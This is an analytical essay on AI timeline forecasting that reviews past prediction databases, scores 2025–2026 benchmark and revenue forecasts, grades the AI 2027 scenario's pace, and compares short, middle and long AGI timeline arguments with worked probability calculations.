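In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in predictions like Simon's, using a database of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level ability, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. When a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the 95 dates don't all refer to the same end state.

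Armstrong and Sotala tested two jokes about AI predictions. They found some support for the old joke that human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They found less support for the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

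Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion rests on a spreadsheet mistake. One column recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala apparently read the column as a list of who was an expert, so several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

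Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although the data are sparse. Predictions in every group except the last still tend to place AI a couple of decades ahead, but they span a wider range of years than in the original finding.

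Armstrong and Sotala's database also overrepresents people who announced striking dates. In the 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The database counts that whole survey as one prediction, the same as a single enthusiast's. Simon's view was probably not typical of the field, even in the decade after he published it.

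On any demanding definition of AGI, every predicted date that has passed was too early. Errors in the other direction can't show up yet, because a prediction of 2060 can't prove too late until AGI arrives. Past predictions are good evidence that confident experts can be wrong by decades, but we can't tell from them whether the cautious experts were wrong too. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* draws a similarly limited conclusion from the spread of dates. If predictions differ by a century, many of them must be inaccurate, but the distribution may still be informative.

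### Todd's scores for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of measurable quantities can be too high or too low. In October 2026 Todd scored a year and a half of such forecasts, including some he had made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
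| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

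Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, even though he was more bullish than most of the panel. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also extended benchmark scores in a straight line. If a score has gone from 2% to 4% in a year, a straight line takes a score of 10% to 12% the next year, whereas steady proportional growth takes it to 20%. (The proportional rule has to break down near the top, since no score can double from 60%.)

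The five errors in the same direction are weaker evidence of bias than five independent errors would be. Anyone who expected the post-2024 speed-up to fade would have forecast too low on all three measures of ability, and probably on revenue too. Todd's own median revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may be too high.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI disclosed that its models had produced and formalized a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

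If a forecaster gives a milestone a constant yearly chance and a median date 30 years away, the chance of reaching it in the first 21 months is about 4% (1 − 0.5^(1.75 ÷ 30)). A single surprise of that size proves little, because a survey with dozens of milestones should occasionally produce one. The surprise is harder to dismiss when the same forecasters also underestimated progress on other measures of mathematical ability.

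Other forecasters had been asked about much the same achievement under different rules. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Because journals are slow, the Metaculus question could stay open for years after an AI solves a problem.

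### Older forecasts were not all too slow

Forecasters were underestimating AI before Todd's period began. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. Three of these were about AI benchmarks, and a fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached it in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

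Both groups expected cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all the settled questions, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as the other group. A simple rule that extended the current trend was more accurate than the typical individual in either group.

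The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did better. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their forecasts for 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. So most of the evidence that forecasters underestimate the pace of progress comes from the last few years, when progress sped up.

Some forecasts have also been too fast. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, such as a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Actual progress was slower. Time horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days, but without a large jump.

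### How 421 people did on 2025

The most encouraging results come from a survey that the website AI Digest (2025) ran between November 2024 and January 2025. Its 421 respondents forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later reviewed the answers. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome. This share should average about 80% if people judge their own uncertainty well.

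| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
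| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, which is very good. These forecasters had short timelines and followed AI closely, and they expected 40% on FrontierMath a year earlier than Todd expected 32%. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore truer of superforecasters and general expert panels than of people who were already convinced that AI was moving fast.

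The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, though. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it, and the combined median fell between the two.

The revenue forecasts were too low, and misreading the question only partly explains the error. AI Digest had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

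A few questions became difficult to grade. Respondents had forecast whether models would reach certain risk levels on OpenAI's own scale, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025. AI Digest said it could no longer settle the question on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but Epoch AI settled it as a yes. The respondents' AGI dates will also be difficult to grade, because the two organizations describe the milestone differently. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI describes this as machines that do every task, seemingly including robotics, while AI Digest's version of the question only requires them to do every *cognitive* task.

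### The pace of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, by estimating how fast real events are progressing compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the group published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion that June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The increase took six months instead of two, so it happened at about one-third of the scenario's pace.

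AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories of prediction, and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. The second figure was higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly kept to schedule. In August the group revised its estimate to 70–90%, but by then it had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so part of the increase may reflect the change in which predictions were graded.

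One of the dropped predictions, that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, was among the least accurate. The best real score was 74.5%. The group also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 the lead looked more like zero to two months. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by the summer of 2026, but this had not happened, and the public was paying less attention to AI than the group had predicted. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. Todd notes that the scenario's largest company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

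The scenario reaches full automation of coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), until December 2027. At 70% it would take until October 2027, and at 90% until March 2027. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario slips in the same proportion as the beginning. It may not, because the beginning is mostly ordinary progress in models and computing, while the rest depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the early grades provide little evidence about that.

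The one item that does test it is AI's contribution to research speed. The group graded this well behind the scenario in February and August, but in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues graded it five months ahead. Either the contribution grew enormously in three months or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

A pace below 100% also isn't a failure by the group's own standards. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario around the most likely year, 2027, but their medians were later. Delays can be much longer than speed-ups, so a forecaster whose most likely arrival is 30 months away might have a median of 40 months, and would then expect the world to move at 75% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events would lag behind the scenario but match the median forecast. Scoring the forecasters would require comparing events with their full probability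 distributions, which they didn't publish for most of the scenario's details.

### From benchmark errors to AGI dates

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue growth fits poorly with the claim about usefulness, since it was faster than either group expected. Still, $100 billion is well under 1% of the American economy, so revenue could exceed every forecast without much visible effect on GDP.

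The people with the best recent scores do not agree about AGI. In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast the benchmark results about equally well, and the later group's small advantage could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. One reason is that two people can forecast the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, for instance, has timelines of several decades largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards AGI.

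Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a similar objection to how people have used METR's findings. The findings are evidence about when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive, but not about how soon Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would follow.

The same reasoning limits how far the recent errors should move an AGI date. A forecaster who dated the Automated Coder (AC) from the trends of early 2025 should move it earlier, because coding is the kind of skill that forecasters underestimated. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, which the median expert puts in 2050, may also depend on work where feedback is slow. Suppose a panelist expects skills with checkable answers to take eight of the 24 remaining years and the slow-feedback work to take the other 16. If the checkable skills arrive in half the time, the date moves to 2046. To halve the whole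 wait and move the date to 2038, the panelist would need evidence that AI is also ahead of schedule at the slow-feedback work, and almost none of the questions scored so far measure that.

Company leaders' dates need a correction in the other direction. Todd found that events they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast allowed two years. Stretching that in the same proportion gives two to six years, or early 2027 to early 2031. Nobody has tested this rule on forecasts more than a few months ahead, or on anything as broad as powerful AI.

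## Combining the estimates, and what short and long brackets assume

Forecasters who use several of these methods get a probability from each. They usually combine these into a single estimate by taking an average, weighted by how much they trust each method.

Suppose the end state is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A model of AI research gives it a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a compute-based model gives 40% and a survey gives 15%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined chance is:

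(0.5 × 70%) + (0.3 × 40%) + (0.2 × 15%) = 35% + 12% + 3% = 50%

The forecaster's median is therefore the end of 2030. The weights are guesses, since nobody can yet score these methods on AGI. Swapping the first and last weights lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 to 33.5%.

Repeating the calculation for later years gives more of the distribution.

| By the end of | Research model (0.5) | Compute model (0.3) | Survey (0.2) | Combined |
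|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 70% | 40% | 15% | 50% |
| 2035 | 85% | 60% | 30% | 66.5% |
| 2045 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 81.5% |

The combined forecast gives an 18.5% probability that AGI arrives after 2045 or never, and the survey contributes 10 of those percentage points despite its small weight. Averaging the three median dates would lose this long tail.

The weights should also change with time. The probability that TED-AI will not arrive by the end of 2030 is 30% under the research model, 60% under the compute model and 85% under the survey. If it hasn't arrived by then, multiplying each probability by that method's old weight and rescaling gives new weights of 30%, 36% and 34%, so the research model goes from having the largest weight to the smallest.

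Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. Here that gives 49%, close to the ordinary average. But if the survey had given 0.1% instead of 15%, the ordinary average would be 47% and the log-odds average 25%. A forecaster who averages log odds therefore has to be wary of any method that gives a probability near 0% or 100%, such as a time-horizon curve that becomes infinite in 2029.

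Methods that share evidence shouldn't each get full weight. Nearly all the methods behind the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates used data from Anthropic, so treating them as six separate estimates would mostly mean counting one company's data six times.

### Allowing for unknown errors

Every model leaves something out, and forecasters usually adjust for this intuitively. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Model gave the Automated Coder (AC) a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the estimates to 60% and 80%.

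A forecaster can get the same numbers by treating "the model is wrong" as one more method. If the forecaster gives the model a weight of 0.8 and gives 0.2 to a vague fallback forecast of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, the results are 60% by 2030 (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%) and 80% by 2035 (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%). Writing the adjustment this way makes it easier to criticize, because a reader can ask why the model has only a one-in-five chance of being badly wrong.

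With known omissions, the forecaster can often tell which way they push the date. In January 2026, Eli Lifland put AC about a year and a half later than his model's estimate, mainly to allow for unknown problems. He put TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

### When the methods date different things

The 50% in the first example is a meaningful probability only because all three numbers refer to TED-AI. Suppose the research model's 70% was for AC, the compute model's 40% was for TED-AI, and the survey's 15% was for full automation of labor (FAOL). The average would still be 50%, but it would not be the probability of any event.

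To fix this, the forecaster has to choose one end state and convert the other estimates to it. Suppose the forecaster chooses FAOL and thinks that AC by 2030 would lead to FAOL by the same date one time in ten. The 70% then becomes 7%. If TED-AI would lead to FAOL one time in four, the 40% becomes 10%. The combined chance of FAOL by 2030 is then 9.5% (3.5 + 3 + 3).

For AC, the conversion goes in the opposite direction. TED-AI and full automation would almost certainly include an AC, so the chance of AC should be at least 40% under the compute model and at least 15% under the survey. If the forecaster chooses 65% for the model and 40% for the survey, the combined chance of AC is 62.5%.

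The same three methods give 62.5% for one milestone and 9.5% for another. Most of the difference comes from the conversions, such as the one-in-ten guess, and forecasters have much less evidence for these than for the trends they started with.

### Hidden conditions

The probabilities also have to assume the same conditions. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* combined two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive, then added an overall judgment that allowed for geopolitics and the economy. Since August 2026, the same group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A recession that cut spending on chips could delay the dates in the earlier forecast but not those in the later ones. Subtracting one date from the other therefore mixes the effect of the new condition with any change in the group's views.

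Before August, the group's members made two different assumptions about slowdowns, so an average of their forecasts would have mixed the two in a way readers couldn't correct for.

In the first example, suppose only the research model's 70% assumes no slowdown. If the forecaster sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival by 2030, the 70% becomes 56% and the combined chance falls from 50% to 43%. The 20% has to be the chance of a slowdown in the futures where TED-AI would otherwise have arrived. Governments are more likely to step in when AI is advancing quickly, so the overall chance of a slowdown is probably too low to use.

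Some forecasters state the conditions their forecasts assume. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary of the views of Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. According to the summary, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, "absent any slowing down". Ryan Greenblatt's spring 2026 forecasts include ordinary regulation but "mostly? probably?" leave out aggressive attempts to slow AI. Someone could plot both forecasts on one axis without noting that their conditions differ.

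### Short timelines: automated research comes first

Most people who expect AGI by the end of 2030 are forecasting when coding or AI research will be automated, and expect general competence to follow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, joined them only recently. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He expects such AI to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

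Patel now expects AI researchers to supply the learning abilities that current models lack, but he hasn't decided that those models were better than he thought. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he pointed out that AI companies were training models in separate skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of effort if the companies were close to a system that learns as people do. In late November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held that the missing abilities make models less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and expect it to automate all white-collar work.

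A forecast of this kind needs several assumptions:

- AI that is excellent at work with checkable answers will also become good at choosing research directions.
- More AI labor will speed up research even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before.
- The automated researchers will be able to fix the weaknesses of today's models, including those that make them poor at other jobs.
- Nobody will slow development down by much.

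In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt tested something close to the first assumption. He gave AI agents two software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He also gave them an AI research task, to improve something that people had already optimized well, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

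The agents did well on software because they could write their own tests and keep fixing the program until it passed. A bad decision slowed them down but didn't ruin the project. On the research task, they were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software that needs few new ideas as on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be four times as long.

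So a forecaster who saw only the software projects would have moved every date earlier, while the research task gives a reason to move AC earlier than the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Greenblatt did both to some extent. He raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a bit under 30%, but still thought that AI was at least several years from matching the top experts' research taste at the current rate. Anthropic's models have since shown hints of better judgment, which weakens his view about research taste, though the evidence covers only a handful of tasks.

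It's also unclear how much research taste AI needs to automate research. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) lists this among the main disagreements between people with short and long timelines. AI might have to match the insights of a superstar researcher, or mediocre ideas might be enough because AI systems are so numerous and fast. Wiblin says he is no closer to an answer than he was a year earlier.

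### Middle timelines: the same system, delayed

Forecasters whose medians fall between 2031 and 2040 often have much the same system in mind, one that could take over a remote job. They expect something to delay its arrival.

Patel's candidate used to be continual learning, or improving from experience on the job. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he thought big companies had failed to transform their work with language models because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labor out of the models, not because managers were stodgy. A model's weights stay fixed, so it has to start from its notes each time.

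The newsletter Interconnects replied that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, a model doesn't need to change its weights if software can store all the relevant information and supply the right parts when the model needs them. It expected better management of such information in 2026, and learning that feels like rapid adaptation in perhaps 2027. If that is right, the continual learning problem delays AGI by a year or two. If a model can't learn a job from notes, however well organized, the delay could last until someone finds a new training method, and there is no trend to extrapolate to estimate when that will happen.

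Unreliability can cause a similar delay. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will complete 100 steps 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. So to keep the same success rate on a job ten times as long, an agent needs an error rate about a tenth as high. This calculation assumes that one error ruins the whole job, which is too pessimistic for software, as Greenblatt's agents showed. It may be about right for a job such as negotiating a contract, where an agent can't take back a mistake in an email the other side has read.

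Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is the usual example of a forecaster who stressed reliability. In October 2025 he said AGI was about a decade away. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noticed that Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent, something like "an employee or an intern that you would hire". When Patel asked him what the bottlenecks were, he answered "Actually making it work", according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025). He based his estimate on an intuitive base rate, drawn from about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me", he says in the transcript *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025).

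Two months later Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. He had been writing about 80% of his code himself and delegating 20%. Fortune (2026) reports that these proportions reversed in December and that, as of March 2026, he had hardly typed a line of code since. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, which fairly describes Karpathy's opinion of the tools but doesn't establish when he now expects AGI. An agent that writes code under the direction of one of the world's best programmers is still some way from the employee he had described. But he had given the poor state of agents as a reason to expect a long wait, and that reason is now much weaker.

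A shortage of suitable data is harder to assess. Nobody knows how much of the skill that models gain from automatically marked problems carries over to work that a computer can't mark. If a lot does, more of the same training may be enough, but otherwise companies could have AI systems that are superhuman at programming and mediocre at running a small business. Wiblin reviewed several experiments in which AI agents ran shops, a café and public events, and judged that the agents had gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He couldn't tell whether their performance on this work was catching up with their performance on tidier tasks, because no measure covers both.

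Weighing these considerations together in July 2026, Wiblin thought full automation of AI research was plausible in 2028, about a year earlier than he had thought in January. He also saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Part of his reason is that by 2030 the AI industry will be using a very large share of the world's chips and memory, so it can't keep growing by taking them from phones and games consoles. A forecaster who accepts this should expect slower progress after 2030 than before, which lengthens the distribution's right tail.

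### Long timelines: the whole economy, with no shortcut

The best-developed case for long timelines is Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), which gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, or 2045, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten years.

Erdil extrapolated AI revenue because he thought no benchmark measured progress toward automating remote jobs. American workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home. He multiplied this by four to cover the whole world, then lowered the result to roughly $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He assumed that AI would have automated remote work when AI revenue reached that figure.

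If the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 NVIDIA had been adding a roughly constant $20 billion in annualized revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. Erdil chose a projection in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. He pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

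Revenue has grown faster since then. OpenAI and Anthropic had $100 billion in combined annualized revenue by July 2026, which had more than tripled in seven months. This is a different series from NVIDIA's, but Erdil's calculation works for it too. Reaching $20 trillion takes 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, revenue would get there in early 2034. If the next doubling takes six months and the growth rate then falls by 30% with each doubling, it would get there around 2043. If the next doubling takes four months and growth slows at the same rate, it would get there in 2037.

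The $20 trillion threshold may be too high, because it assumes that AI will earn about as much as people do for the same work. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks, in which AI continued to cost around 3% as much as a person even as the tasks got longer. If that held for all remote work and competition kept prices close to costs, AI could replace $20 trillion of labor for $600 billion, six times the July revenue. Cheaper labor would create more demand, so AI revenue would be higher than that, but it might still be far below $20 trillion.

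Erdil expects the opposite to happen to costs. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research agents do. He thinks this advantage will keep shrinking as AI moves on to tasks evolution shaped the human brain to do well. To automate all remote work, AI would then need about as much computing power as the human workers' brains. Erdil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^25 operations a second, while all of NVIDIA's data center chips at the end of 2024 could perform 4 × 10^21, a 2,500-fold gap. If the world's AI computing power keeps tripling each year, as Wiblin says it has, the gap closes in about seven years, around the start of 2032. So this part of the argument supports a date after 2040 only if growth in the supply of chips slows a lot.

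Finally, Erdil argued that nothing inside an AI company will speed the process up. He thought automating a researcher's job is about as hard as automating remote work in general, and that research would soon run short of chips and data even if labor were unlimited. He gave only a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. METR found that Anthropic's progress has doubled, which is much less than a tenfold increase but in the direction Erdil thought unlikely.

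Erdil still expects AI to have large effects. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, with Tamay Besiroglu. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, the two rejected an intelligence explosion but expected explosive economic growth once automation was broad, with the economy eventually doubling every year. In their account, the feedback driving this growth runs through factories and investment as well as software, so it can't start until AI is doing much of the world's work.

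Other long forecasts depend more on the end state they assume than on any such theory. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median is 2050, has to allow for whichever mainly non-physical occupation takes AI the longest. A forecaster who includes physical work must also allow for progress in robotics, and Epoch AI finds that most humanoid robots can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Requiring wide deployment adds a further delay. By early 2026 models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many jobs, but the economic effects were still muted, as Epoch AI notes.

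Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for "full automation" is now 2040, the last year of the middle bracket. His median has moved five years earlier in 19 months if the phrase still means remote work, and further if it now includes physical work.

### One forecaster, several milestones

Two forecasters' dates can differ because they disagree about AI or because they are predicting different milestones. Comparing one person's forecasts for several milestones can isolate the second cause. Greenblatt made such forecasts in April 2026, using Cotra's idea of parity, the point at which AI contributes more to a field than people do. The yearly figures come from a machine-written summary of his post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*.

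| Milestone | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 11% | 27% | 39% |
| Parity in AI research | 7% | 19% | 30% |
| TED-AI | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| Parity in making AI hardware and fighting wars | 3% | 9% | 17% |

The last milestone covers everything from mining and chip factories to military strategy, so it needs capable robots. Greenblatt thought AC was more than twice as likely as this milestone to arrive by the end of 2028. His median was early 2031 for parity in AI research, about mid-2034 for TED-AI and late 2034 for the last milestone. He can therefore be quoted, on the same evidence, as expecting "powerful AI" in 2031 or in 2034, depending on which milestone the term refers to.

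Even small changes in a definition can change the probability a forecaster assigns. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance to parity in AI research by the end of 2028, but about 26% to full automation, which he defined as the point where firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. Cotra has used a looser threshold for full automation, a slowdown of less than 25%.

Greenblatt estimated a wait of about 1.75 years between parity in AI research and TED-AI, if parity came before 2035, even though his medians for the two milestones are three and a half years apart. The gap between two medians can be longer than the likely wait between the events. For example, a project might have two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for the first stage is one year. Both stages go quickly only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the median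 for the whole project is 11 years. The medians are ten years apart, although the second stage will probably take one year. Greenblatt adds that reaching the first milestone early would be a sign of fast progress, which shortens the expected wait for the next.

### Several forecasters, one milestone

Cotra's median for parity in AI research was early 2030, a year before Greenblatt's. This gap between two forecasters on the same milestone is much smaller than the gap between Greenblatt's own dates for research and for hardware.

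Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo work on the same model, so they could trace their disagreement about AC to particular inputs. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's settings put AC in June 2028 and Lifland's put it in November 2029. According to the AI Futures Project, changing Kokotajlo's doubling time for METR's horizons from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved his date to October 2028. The remaining gap of just over a year came from Lifland's longer required time horizon, which nobody can measure.

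Kokotajlo's personal median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, so the model didn't capture everything behind their forecasts. Lifland attributed the biggest remaining difference to "vibes". When they extrapolated from coding agents, Kokotajlo felt the answer was 2027 or 2028, and Lifland felt it would take longer.

Kokotajlo and Erdil seem much further apart, but their dates are for different events. In their November 2026 discussion, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median of 2040 was for full automation. When they considered the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Patel says both thought this wasn't a huge difference. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so a single piece of evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion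 as in one that isn't would bring him to 50%.

They also disagreed about how well future AI would treat people. Their disagreement about the date is mostly over whether automated research speeds up further research, and events over the next two years should provide evidence on that. Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that are easier to check. He expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store.

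### Evidence against each bracket

| Bracket | Capability usually dated | Mechanism assumed | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (by the end of 2030) | AC or SAR, then TED-AI | Automated research speeds up AI progress and supplies the skills that models lack | AI does nearly all the research at a leading company for a year or more, and its models improve no faster or stay poor at work without checkable answers |
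| Middle (2031–2040) | AI that can do a remote job as an employee would | Continual learning, reliability or data delays the system, and chip supply grows more slowly after 2030 | Before 2029, an agent learns an unfamiliar office job over several months as well as a new hire does |
| Long (after 2040) | All remote work, or every occupation, at a competitive cost | Revenue growth slows, harder tasks need far more computing power, and research has no strong feedback loop | AI revenue still doubles every year in the early 2030s, algorithms improve ten times as fast without many more chips, or general-purpose robots pay for themselves in ordinary workplaces |

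## Arguments that present methods will not reach general competence soon

Many AI researchers doubt that today's methods can lead to AGI, however much companies improve them. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of them thought scaling current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

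### What the 76% rejected

The respondents were judging whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, not when AGI would arrive. Scaling an approach means using it with more computing power, more data and bigger models. In early 2025, a respondent could reasonably have taken this to mean pre-training larger networks on more text. Since then, companies have relied much more on reinforcement learning and on agents. Respondents who had only pre-training in mind weren't judging these methods, while those who included reinforcement learning were making a stronger claim. The 76% figure includes both groups.

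A forecaster can agree with the majority that scaling probably won't be enough and still expect AGI soon, because somebody may soon find whatever is missing. Suppose a forecaster gives scaling a 24% chance of being enough, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at 80% if it is enough and 45% if AGI needs a new idea. The overall chance is then about 53% (0.24 × 80% + 0.76 × 45%), so the forecaster's median date falls before the end of 2032.

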